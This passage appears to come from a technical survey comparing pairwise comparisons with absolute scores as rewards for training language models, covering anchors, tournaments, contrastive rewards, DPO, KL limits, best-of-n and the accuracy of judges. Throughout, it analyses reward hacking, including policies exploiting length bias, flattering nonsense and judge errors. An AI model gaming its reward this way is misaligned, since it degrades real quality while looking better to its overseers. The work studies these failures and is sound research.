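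A fixed anchor also becomes less informative as the policy improves. If the policy beats the anchor with probability p, the Bradley-Terry sigmoid has a slope of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. A given improvement therefore raises the reward about a fifth as much at 95% as at 50%. Xu's team regards this as protection against reward hacking, but it weakens the reward for real improvements just as much.

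PPO's extra network adds a further complication, because the reward it has to predict now depends on the anchor, which the policy is never given. Xu's team tested the network with and without the anchor as an input. Including it raised the result on reasoning from 36.8 to 39.5 and on coding from 15.8 to 18.9, but lowered the result on instruction following from 38.4 to 38.0.

### A random anchor from the group

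An anchor can also come from the policy's current outputs, so that it improves along with the policy. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained models for creative writing this way, mainly in Chinese. Their judge writes a critique of two texts and then gives each a score from 0 to 10. For each prompt, the training program picks one output in the group at random as the anchor and compares the group with it:

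reward = +1 if the output scores higher than the anchor, and −1 otherwise

If the judge votes more than once, the output must win every vote to get +1. The program uses these rewards as advantages without normalising them.

If C is the anchor for the four summaries from before, A and B get +1 and D gets −1. If B is the anchor, only A gets +1. An output's average reward over all possible anchors is 2w − 1, where w is its win rate in the group. For example, B loses to A and beats C and D, so its win rate is 2/3 and its average reward is 1/3. A random anchor therefore gives the same information on average as a full set of comparisons, but with more noise. For a group of eight, it needs 7 comparisons instead of 28.

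The noise is considerable, because an unusually strong or weak anchor gives nearly every output the same reward. Jia and colleagues also worry about anchors with superficial features to which the judge is too sensitive. They discard a group when

| sum of rewards | / G > 0.6

In a group of 16, this means at least 13 outputs have the same reward. A random anchor is equally likely to have any rank in its group, so if the judge's verdicts form a consistent ranking, the filter discards roughly 40% of groups. This wastes the computation the policy used to generate those outputs and the judge used to compare them.

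Jia's team also considered using the best output from an earlier round as the anchor, but rejected the idea because the policy's outputs soon surpass it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise compares each output in a group with one shared member of that group, but judges each pair in both orders. It argues that comparisons with a shared anchor give more consistent rewards than the same number of comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

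### Tournaments

A tournament spends its comparisons more selectively. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues tested five formats on an agent that plans trips. The agent reasons, calls tools such as map searches and then writes an answer. The judge reads two complete transcripts and gives each a score, and the program adds up the scores from both presentation orders. Whatever the format, the result is a ranking from 0 (best) to N − 1 (worst) for N outputs, which becomes a reward:

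reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

Four outputs receive rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which equal the win rates from a consistent ranking. The program then normalises these rewards within the group, as GRPO does.

The formats work as follows:

- In a **round robin**, every output meets every other, as in *Pref-GRPO*.
- In **anchor-based ranking**, every output meets one anchor, which the policy writes by always choosing its most probable next word. The scores from these meetings determine the ranking.
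- A **Swiss system** has a fixed number of rounds, three for eight outputs, and pairs outputs that have the same record so far. Ties go to the output whose opponents won more often.
- In **double elimination**, an output leaves after its second defeat. The first pairings are random.
- **Seeded single elimination** starts with anchor-based ranking and uses the result to draw up a knockout bracket, in which the strongest output meets the weakest. An output leaves after one defeat.

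Seeding matters because a knockout can eliminate a good output early. In a random bracket of eight, the two best outputs have a one in seven chance of meeting in the first round. The loser then finishes fifth at best, so its reward is at most 0.43 instead of the 0.86 for second place.

Zhang's team trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each format, using groups of eight. It then measured how often the trained agent's plans beat baseline plans from stronger commercial models, as judged by two other language models.

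| Format | Comparisons for N outputs | For N = 8 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor-based ranking | N − 1 | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | about (N/2) · log₂ N | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 2N − 2 | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 32.9% |

Each comparison takes two judge calls, one for each order of the two outputs, so a round robin among eight outputs takes 56 calls and a seeded knockout takes 28. Zhang and colleagues chose the seeded knockout because it performs almost as well as the round robin with half the calls. With sixteen outputs, the round robin takes 240 calls and the knockout takes 60.

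The table supports this choice less firmly than it seems. The mean covers five kinds of task with 50 test queries each, and one of them, searching for nearby places, accounts for nearly all the differences between formats. On that task, the win rate ranged from 41.3% with anchor-based ranking to 69.9% with the seeded knockout. On the other four tasks, every format averaged between 23% and 25%, and the seeded knockout was the lowest. With 250 queries, the mean has a standard error of roughly three points. Training with any of the formats fairly clearly helped, but there is much more doubt about which format is best.

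A knockout also leaves most of the ranking undecided. With eight outputs, the bracket separates first place from second, but two outputs tie for third and four tie for fifth. The program breaks these ties using each output's average score across its matches. Tied outputs earned their scores against different opponents, so comparing those scores is close to absolute scoring, and six of the eight places depend on it.

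Several groups have since used tournaments. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests four pairwise reward models by training a policy against each, using a double-elimination tournament to compute the rewards. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) applies tournament rewards to long-form writing and includes win rates from a full round robin as a baseline.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, extend the seeded knockout to the individual steps of an agent's work. In *ArenaRL*, every step in a transcript gets the same advantage, including the useless ones. In *ArenaFlow*, the judge also names the steps that decided each match, and those steps get a bonus:

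advantage of a step = A + max(A, 0) · g

A is the advantage of the whole transcript, and g is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the step contributed to the transcript's wins. Steps that the judge names in later rounds count for more, because the opponents there are stronger. If a transcript has an advantage of 1.5, its most important step gets about 3 and a step that the judge never names gets 1.5. Transcripts with a negative advantage get no bonus. The method gives more precise feedback if the judge is right about which steps mattered, but the judge's errors can now enter the reward through g as well as A.

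### Comparisons computed from scores

A program can also compute comparisons from absolute scores, with no extra judge calls. The simplest version scores each output alone and then counts how many others in the group scored lower. This keeps the order of the scores but discards the distances between them. Wang's team did this with the scores of UnifiedReward, the reward model that had made the team's pictures drift towards a dark style, and reports that the drift became much weaker.

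The other versions compare an output's score with the score of a reference answer. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, proposed an early one. Before training, they sampled up to five answers per prompt from the starting model and scored them. During training they subtracted the average of those scores:

contrastive reward = r(y) − average of r over the reference answers

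The reference answers require a few extra calls per prompt, but only once. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained by PPO, contrastive rewards did better than ordinary scores. On prompts that test harmlessness, evaluators preferred the contrastive model's answer in 32.4% of cases and the ordinary PPO model's in 14.7%, and called the rest ties. GPT-4 judged first, and people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or saw a tie. For summaries, GPT-4 alone preferred the contrastive model in 39% of cases and the ordinary PPO model in 12%. On a second safety dataset, with people involved in the judging, the lead was smaller, at 36.7% to 30.6%. On helpfulness prompts, the lead grew from 2.9 points with one reference answer to 18.5 with five, although each of these tests used only about a hundred prompts.

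Subtracting the average leaves the ideal policy unchanged, because the average is constant for each prompt, but it can make training less noisy. Shen and colleagues also argue that contrastive rewards give less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. Their proof assumes that scores are either 0 or 1, and that the model accepts a bad answer with probability c₀ and rejects a good one with probability c₁. The contrastive reward then shrinks by a factor of 1 − c₀ − c₁, but the expected difference between the ordinary scores of a good and a bad answer shrinks by the same factor without any reference. GRPO has made the method largely redundant, because it already subtracts the group's mean.

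Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, put the difference through a sigmoid:

reward = average over references of sigmoid( r(y) − r(reference) )

Preference as Reward uses the Bradley-Terry probability that the output beats a reference, according to the reward model, as the reward. It uses ten references from the starting model by default, but one worked about as well. Taking the sigmoid of the raw score without a reference worked considerably worse.

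The sigmoid flattens high scores. An output 5 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.993 and one 8 points above gets 0.9997, so the last three points add almost nothing. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predictions tracked an outside judge's verdicts up to a predicted win probability of about 0.8 and became unreliable above that.

In their main experiment, they trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO and various rewards. They compared each trained model with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and correcting for response length. A win rate of 50% means no change.

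| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score from an average of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score led the model to write nonsense. When asked for presentation slides about computer chips in aerospace, one policy trained this way wrote about "sculpting celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". Preference as Reward prevented this, but so did rescaling the score between its running minimum and maximum, which uses no reference. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the reward within bounds. Comparing with a reference had a clearer advantage in longer training. During a second pass through the data, Preference as Reward kept a steady win rate while the win rates of the other two methods fell.

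The method mainly delays the damage. Fu's team reports that it has little effect on the best checkpoint of a run, and that its main benefit is to make the choice of when to stop training less critical. This makes sense because the sigmoid always rises with the score, so the output with the highest score still gets the highest reward, even if it is the wrong answer.

Under GRPO the results were mixed:

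- With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 on raw scores. Preference as Reward also declined but ended near 0.62.
- With Gemma2-9B, both rewards rose late in training while the win rates fell slightly.
- With Qwen3-4B, neither run collapsed, and raw scores ended slightly ahead, at about 0.84 against 0.81.

Fu's team suspects that the method helps PPO mainly by keeping its reward-predicting network stable, and GRPO has no such network. Group normalisation is probably another reason. Suppose two outputs in a group score 5 points above the reference and two score 8 points above. The sigmoid squeezes their rewards to 0.993 and 0.9997, but dividing by the tiny standard deviation restores advantages of −1 and +1. GRPO undoes the flattening whenever all the outputs in a group are well above the reference, so the flattening remains only in groups with a wider mix of scores.

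### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the conversion altogether, because it fits the policy to labelled pairs with no judge in the loop. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log sigmoid( β · [ log( P(winner) / P₀(winner) ) − log( P(loser) / P₀(loser) ) ] )

P is an answer's probability under the current policy, and P₀ is its probability under the starting model. They are equal at the start, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to about 0.63. The term in square brackets, multiplied by β, takes the place of the difference between two scores in the Bradley-Terry model.

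Without feedback on new outputs, the policy cannot discover by trial and error what a judge overrates, but it can still learn the flaws in the labels. This fits the rise and fall in quality described in the previous section. DPO performed well on ordinary dialogue data in the experiments by Fu's team. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reached a win rate of about 0.74, well above both GRPO runs, although the reward model scored its outputs lower.

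## Why might comparisons be harder to exploit?

Comparisons differ from absolute scores in three ways that could protect against reward hacking. An error that affects both outputs equally cancels out, a win rate cannot rise above 1, and a ranking does not record how far apart two outputs are. Each property helps under certain conditions, but none changes which output the judge ranks highest, so a policy can still find a flaw that makes the judge rank bad outputs above good ones.

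### Errors that cancel

Suppose a judge overrates every answer to a certain prompt by three points. Subtracting one answer's score from another's cancels the error. Xu and colleagues give this as one reason for rewarding a policy with comparisons. A judge that only has to pick the better answer doesn't need to keep its scores consistent from prompt to prompt.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* works out how much cancellation helps when developers train a reward model on numerical ratings. It assumes that the average rating has two parts:

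rating of answer a to prompt x = f(x, a) + c(x)

The reward model has to learn f. The term c(x) depends only on the prompt and can be anything, such as the effect of a topic that makes raters give lower scores. The paper compares two ways of learning f. Value regression fits the model's scores to the ratings themselves. Value difference regression fits the differences between the model's scores to the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. Both ratings contain c(x), so subtracting one from the other cancels it.

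Suppose, for example, that the reward model can use only the length of an answer. One prompt has answers of 50 and 60 words, with ratings of 8 and 9. Another has answers of 150 and 160 words, with ratings of 3 and 4. The longer answer is better for both prompts, but the best straight line through all four ratings slopes down by about 0.05 points per word, because the prompt with long answers got low ratings. Value regression therefore ranks both pairs wrongly. Value difference regression fits the difference within each pair, which is a gain of one point per ten words for both prompts, so it ranks them correctly.

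When the reward model comes from a finite list of candidate functions, the paper proves these limits on the average squared error, leaving out constants and logarithms:

value regression: m + (F² + F·R)/Nₓ + σ²/N

value difference regression: F²/Nₓ + (σ² + F·R)/N

Nₓ is the number of prompts, N is the total number of ratings, and σ² is the noise in the ratings. F is the largest value a candidate function can take, and R is the largest possible rating. The term m is the error of the best candidate on the list, including any part of c(x) that the candidates cannot reproduce. More data does not reduce m, but taking differences removes it. Taking differences also divides F·R by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts, so extra answers to the same prompts help more. In a case constructed in the paper, value regression keeps choosing worse answers no matter how many prompts it gets,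 while value difference regression almost always chooses the best one.

Neither value regression nor value difference regression is always better when the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features. If nearly all answers to a prompt are alike in the feature that matters, the differences between them provide little information, but ratings from different prompts may still provide plenty. In simulations with 200 prompts and eight answers each, value regression chose better answers whenever c(x) was zero, but value difference regression did better as c(x) grew. The team also tested both methods on answers from a small Llama model, using existing reward models to rate them. With 512 ratings per prompt, value difference regression had 10 to 24% lower regret (the shortfall in reward from the best choice). Its advantage was clear only with about 64 or more ratings per prompt.

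These results are about training the reward model. Both methods produce a model that scores one answer at a time, so the policy still receives an absolute score. The errors that cancel are mostly ones a policy could not have exploited, because a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the ideal policy.

A policy exploits errors that differ between outputs, and subtraction leaves those in place. Suppose a judge overrates a prompt by three points and also adds one point for every 50 words:

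| | Answer A (100 words) | Answer B (200 words) | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Error shared by both answers | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Bonus for length | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Judge's score | 11 | 12 | −1 |

The comparison cancels the shared error, but the length bonus reverses the result. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should win 73% of comparisons but wins only 27%. The policy controls the length of its own answer but not its opponent's, so adding 50 words shifts the score difference in its favor by one point, regardless of the opponent's answer.

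A judge that reads both answers at once may make different mistakes from one that scores them separately, but that would be a difference in accuracy, unrelated to cancellation.

### A reward with a ceiling

Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, a KL penalty can limit how far the ideal policy moves. Write w for the policy's win rate, D for its KL divergence from the starting policy, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise w − β·D. The starting policy has a divergence of zero, so its value is just its own win rate, w₀. The ideal policy must do at least as well:

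w − β·D ≥ w₀, and therefore D ≤ (w − w₀)/β ≤ 1/β

If the opponent is the starting policy, w₀ is one half and the limit drops to 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, the limit falls from 10 nats to 5 (nats are the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). At 5 nats, a typical output is roughly 150 times more likely than it was at the start.

The same argument works for an absolute score only if the score has a maximum. Without one, scores can be heavy-tailed, meaning that the share of outputs above a given score shrinks more slowly than exponentially as that score rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policy then reaches an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy.

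Suppose that a share 1/t² of the starting policy's outputs score above t, so one in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about ten points or more on average, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.08 nats. It can gain as much by writing outputs that score above a million just once in 100,000 times, at a divergence of 0.00015 nats. Its true quality has hardly changed, because nearly all its outputs are the same as before. No KL penalty can prevent this, because the penalty shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, while the gain stays the same.

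A win rate prevents a rare output with an extreme score from dominating the policy's average reward. If the policy writes some output 1% of the time, that output can add at most 0.01 to the win rate. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward avoids the problem. The bound has to apply to each output, so putting the policy's average score through a sigmoid does not help.

However, real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa's group tested two open reward models on random strings, and one of them also on text from a chat model. They found mostly light tails, though one test was ambiguous. They also prove that if the judge's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty leads to ever higher quality. Since policies do overoptimise in practice, they suspect that the errors are not independent of quality, and that the outputs a judge overrates most tend to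 be bad. A ceiling on the reward does not correct errors of this kind.

Developers don't need comparisons to get a ceiling, because they can also clip an absolute score or put it through a sigmoid. The limit on divergence also loosens as the penalty gets weaker. Xu's team used a β of 0.001 and a fixed anchor, so the formula allows up to 1,000 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n sampling has a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.2 nats for n = 512. In experiments described below, quality has already fallen at that distance.

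### Saturation and the choice of opponent

Once an output wins 99% of its comparisons, further improvement can add at most 0.01 to its reward. With β at 0.1, that gain can offset the penalty on at most 0.1 nats of extra divergence. Xu and colleagues consider this saturation a protection against reward hacking. They also show that smaller advantages lower an upper limit on how far a single update can move the policy. Halving every advantage cuts that limit to a quarter. But a limit on each step does not limit the total distance over thousands of steps, and exploiting a flaw that turns a losing answer into a winning one earns nearly the full reward before saturation sets in.

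Saturation also requires a fixed opponent. If the opponent is the starting policy, the policy's win rate rises towards 1, leaving little room for the reward to increase. If the policy's current outputs are compared with each other, as in *Pref-GRPO*, the opponent improves at the same rate as the policy. The average win rate then stays at one half, and the policy can always gain reward by producing outputs that rank higher.

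We can calculate how large this effect could be by assuming that the judge always picks the output with the higher score and that there are no ties. An output's win rate against the starting policy is then its percentile among the starting policy's outputs, as Beirami and colleagues point out. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the ideal policy gives each output a weight proportional to e^(percentile/β), and its divergence is about log(1/β) − 1.

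If the opponents are the policy's own outputs, training settles only when each output's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(w/β), where w is now the output's win rate against the current policy. The divergence is then about 1/(2β) − log(1/β). The limit of 1/(2β) still holds, but the policy comes much closer to it. The table also includes a normally distributed absolute score with a standard deviation of 1, for which the ideal policy's divergence is 1/(2β²).

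| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting policy | 1.3 nats | 3.6 nats | 5.9 nats |
| Win rate against the policy's own outputs | 2.7 nats | 45 nats | 493 nats |
| Normally distributed score | 50 nats | 5,000 nats | 500,000 nats |

No real policy would move 500,000 nats from its starting point, and training usually stops well before the policy stops changing. The unit of an absolute score is also arbitrary, so multiplying the score by 0.1 has the same effect as making the penalty ten times as strong. Comparing the first two rows is more informative because both use win rates. When the penalty is weak, the fixed opponent provides most of the protection.

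Group normalisation weakens the penalty further. In a group of eight with a consistent ranking, the win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33. Dividing by it triples the reward, which has the same effect as cutting β to a third.

### Rankings keep the judge's favourite

A ranking limits how much credit a single extreme score can earn, but the output with that score still comes first. Suppose honest answers to a prompt score between 1 and 10, and a block of flattering nonsense scores 10.1. The nonsense beats every honest answer. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average score always writes the nonsense, and so does the policy with the highest win rate. The same is true of any reward that keeps the judge's order, including the sigmoid-shaped rewards described earlier. (If the judge's preferences run in a circle, there may be no single favourite.)

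With a KL penalty, rankings can help a good deal, again depending on the opponent. Suppose β = 0.01 and the judge ranks one kind of nonsense above everything else, but the starting policy writes it only once in a million answers. Under the assumptions of the table above, using the win rate against the starting policy as the reward can make an output at most about 1/β times as likely as before. The nonsense becomes 100 times as likely and appears once in 10,000 answers. If the policy's outputs are compared with its own outputs instead, the nonsense ends up as 86% of what it writes.

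An absolute score has no such general limit. With the same β, if two answers start out equally likely and one scores one point higher, that answer becomes e^100 times as likely as the other.

Ranking answers against those of a fixed opponent can stop a rare flaw from becoming common. This helps less with flaws that are already common, such as padding, because the starting policy already writes many long answers. If the judge prefers the longest 1% of answers to all others, the policy can shift to writing almost only answers of that length, with little penalty.

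### Best-of-n: winning more while getting worse

Best-of-n sampling makes it easy to see how far a judge's win rate can depart from quality. The output it keeps depends only on how the judge ranks the candidates, so consistent comparisons would select the same output as the scores.

Beirami's group gives a simple argument for how often the selected output beats a fresh one from the starting policy. If we draw n + 1 outputs and set one aside as the opponent, the judge ranks the opponent highest with probability 1/(n + 1), and otherwise the output selected from the other n wins. The win rate is therefore n/(n + 1), or a little less if there are ties, and it rises with n however poor the judge is.

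Suppose the quality of the starting policy's outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, except that one output in 10,000 is worthless and the judge prefers it to everything else. The judge ranks all other outputs correctly.

| Outputs drawn | Win rate according to the judge | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.90 |
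| 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.37 |

The judge's preference for good answers matters more than the chance of drawing a worthless one up to about 100 outputs, after which the reverse is true. Someone who watched only the judge's win rate would see steady improvement.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this can happen even if both the judge's score and the true reward have a maximum. In their worst case, the regret of best-of-n grows in proportion to √(n · ε²), where ε² is the judge's average squared error on the starting policy's outputs, so sampling four times as many outputs can double the regret. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, compare the two results and conclude that a high win rate does not imply low regret.

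Experiments show the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a reward model chose among answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from 512 answers per problem. Accuracy also fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on harder mathematics problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on difficult reasoning tasks. By the reward model's scores, the selected answers would have beaten newly generated ones up to 99.8% of the time.

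Converting scores to win rates does not prevent reward hacking. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) convert a judge's scores to percentiles, which equal win rates against the starting policy, and true quality can still rise and then fall. They compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the value. In one experiment with 60,000 responses to a single prompt, they reversed the relation between score and quality for only the top-scoring ones. Even when this affected just the top 5%, best-of-n did noticeably worse from about 50 samples onwards than a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring response. The softer rule's average quality was about 10% higher.

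Drawing more samples can help even when the judge is flawed. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, used best-of-n to choose the movements of a simulated robot arm. Their judge was a physics simulator to which they had added errors. Over 60 task settings, raising n from 1 to 75 increased the share of tasks that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With a perfect judge, the share reached 49.8%, so the errors removed about half of the gain on average.

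On one task, however, with errors in the predicted positions of objects, the robot handed over a soda can in 50% of attempts at n = 5 but only 10% at n = 75. Each figure comes from ten attempts, and Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it showed a strong effect.

### Coin flips in a group

*Pref-GRPO* recommends win rates as a remedy for the illusory advantage, but win rates can also produce full-sized advantages when the outputs are equally good.

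Take eight equally good outputs and a judge that must pick a winner in every pair. If its verdicts are coin flips, each output plays seven comparisons and wins each with a probability of one half. The win rates then have a typical spread of

√(0.25 / 7) ≈ 0.19

around the mean of 0.5. Group normalisation divides by this spread, which multiplies every difference from the mean by about 5.3. An output that happens to win six of its seven comparisons gets an advantage of about 1.9, more than the 1.53 that the best of eight outputs gets when the ranking is consistent. On average, one such lucky output turns up in every two groups.

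The spread can never be zero either, because each output's seven comparisons cannot split evenly into wins and losses. The closest possible result is four outputs with three wins each and four with four wins each, which still gives advantages of −1 and +1.

Most of this is noise, which averages out over many groups. But normalisation enlarges a small, consistent bias by the same factor. Suppose half of the outputs are long, and the judge picks the long one in 52% of pairs that contain one long and one short output. The long outputs have an average win rate only 0.023 higher than the short ones. After normalisation, their average advantage is about 0.12 higher, and they get that bonus in every group throughout training.

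Letting the judge call ties would help with the noise. If it calls every pair in a group a tie, all the win rates are 0.5, and a training program can drop the group because there is nothing to learn from it.

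## Are comparisons more accurate than scores?

Comparisons are usually more accurate than scores when both outputs are ordinary. They can be less accurate when the worse output has an attractive feature unrelated to the task, such as a confident tone. These findings come from tests on fixed outputs, in which no policy trains against the judge.

Accuracy depends on both random error, like the coin flips above, and bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Comparing reduced random error in most tests but increased bias in several, and bias is the kind of error a policy can exploit.

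### Random error in people

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published the law of comparative judgment, a model of how people compare things such as weights or samples of handwriting. He assumed that the impression an item makes varies from one occasion to the next, and that people pick whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If both impressions follow a normal distribution with the same spread σ, then

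P(A beats B) = Φ( (a − b) / (σ · √(2 − 2ρ)) )

a and b are the average impressions, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the two impressions. Replacing Φ with a sigmoid gives the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A leads by one point and σ is also one point. A wins 76% of the time with no correlation, 84% with a correlation of 0.5, and 99% with a correlation of 0.9.

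Comparing might be more accurate than scoring because a person's errors in judging two items together are correlated. Someone in a strict mood is strict about both items, so the effect of the mood cancels when they compare them. Scores given on separate occasions share less of this error, so less of it cancels.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether comparisons are more accurate than scores, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 people. Some gave a number for every item, and the others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The team then turned the first group's numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

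| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
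| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

The taglines and search results have no correct answers, so their "errors" are the share of answers on which people disagreed. People did better on every task when comparing, though only slightly on taglines. Comparing saved time partly because each comparison covers two items, so people needed to give fewer answers.

Given these results, scores and comparisons evidently have different kinds of random error. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a follow-up to this study, explains that if they had the same kind, scores would contain at least as much information as comparisons, because anyone with two scores can work out which is higher. People therefore probably don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting.

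A comparison still gives only one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can give several. Shah's team calculated how this affects the error in estimating the quality of d items from n judgements. With scores, the best achievable average squared error is d·σ²/n, where σ is the noise in the scores. With comparisons, it is a constant times the same expression, where σ is the noise in the comparisons. More data therefore reduces the error at the same rate in both formats, and comparisons are more accurate if their noise is low enough. It is unclear how low the noise must be, because the theorem puts only loose limits on the constant. If the true qualities lie between −1 and 1 and the noise is 2, the constant could be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 280. Shah's team advises first running a small trial with known answers to measure the noise in each format.

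Experts also seem to benefit from comparing. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), art experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. The difference was largest for overall quality and smaller for more clearly defined aspects, such as the use of colour.

### Random error in language-model judges

Language models may compare more reliably than they score. Yu (2026) tested this in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* with LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a policy lands a spacecraft. Yu collected 2,046 text descriptions of what the craft did from a given moment onwards, grouped by that moment. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each description from 0 to 10, compared pairs, and ranked whole groups. The correct answer for each pair came from the simulator's own reward, and a tie counted as half right.

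| Judge | Accuracy, scoring | Accuracy, comparing two | Accuracy, ranking a group | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

Comparing and ranking both beat scoring by 7 to 11 points. The stronger judge ranked slightly better than the weaker one but scored slightly worse, because it created many ties by giving 731 of the descriptions a 9 and another 274 a 0. Its rankings almost never contained ties and were more consistent when Yu changed the order of the descriptions, at 0.87 against 0.74 for Flash-Lite.

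Ties account for much of the gap. Without them, Flash-Lite's scores were right about 63% of the time and Flash's about 61%, much closer to the figures for comparing. The tied pairs may have been harder, so excluding them could slightly overstate how accurate scoring is. Accuracy was close to chance in every format when the true difference was very small, but comparing was 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate when the difference was clear.

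An accuracy of 66% understates how well the judges did, because some of their "errors" came from how the simulator ranked the outcomes. Both judges ranked a crash below a safe outcome almost every time. They agreed with the simulator only 62 to 66% of the time when one craft had "come to rest" and the other had run out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the craft was already standing still on both legs, and the simulator withheld the landing bonus only because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges' verdicts were reasonable, since they were told the goal was to come to rest on the pad, with no mention of engines.

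*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a larger gap with chatbot answers. GPT-5 judged the same 7,000 pairs by scoring and by comparing, and reference scores supplied with the data determined which answer was better. When scoring, the judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 59.8% of pairs tied. When comparing, it could declare a tie but did so in only 3.9% of pairs. With ties counted as half right, accuracy was 60.5% for scores and 80.6% for comparisons.

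The judge could detect a difference between many of the answers with tied scores. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference preferred one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Offering a finer scale evidently doesn't help if the judge keeps using the same few numbers.

However, in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, which also accounted for the tokens each method used, Landesberg found that a full set of comparisons did worse than scoring. The choice of judge also matters a lot. When GPT-5 chose among four answers by score, it achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random pick. GPT-5.2 achieved 69% on a smaller sample of prompts.

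Comparisons have random error too. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested two judges by repeating identical comparisons ten times at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's answers repeatable. One judge's verdict varied on about 7.5% of items and the other's on about 21%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average gap between two answers' scores was only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for another. Both judges still picked winners when asked to compare, but on many of the closest pairs the winner changed between attempts.

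### Attractive but irrelevant features

Picking a winner is only useful if the judge picks it for the right reason. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested what happens when an irrelevant feature makes one answer more appealing. They recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge preferred, then had another model make the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. They counted the preference as flipped if the judge now chose the rewritten answer.

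| Judge | Flips, scoring | Flips, comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, about 35% of comparisons flipped, but only 9% of scores did. All three styles had similar effects, and the larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones. The judge evaluated each pair in both orders, so position bias doesn't explain the result.

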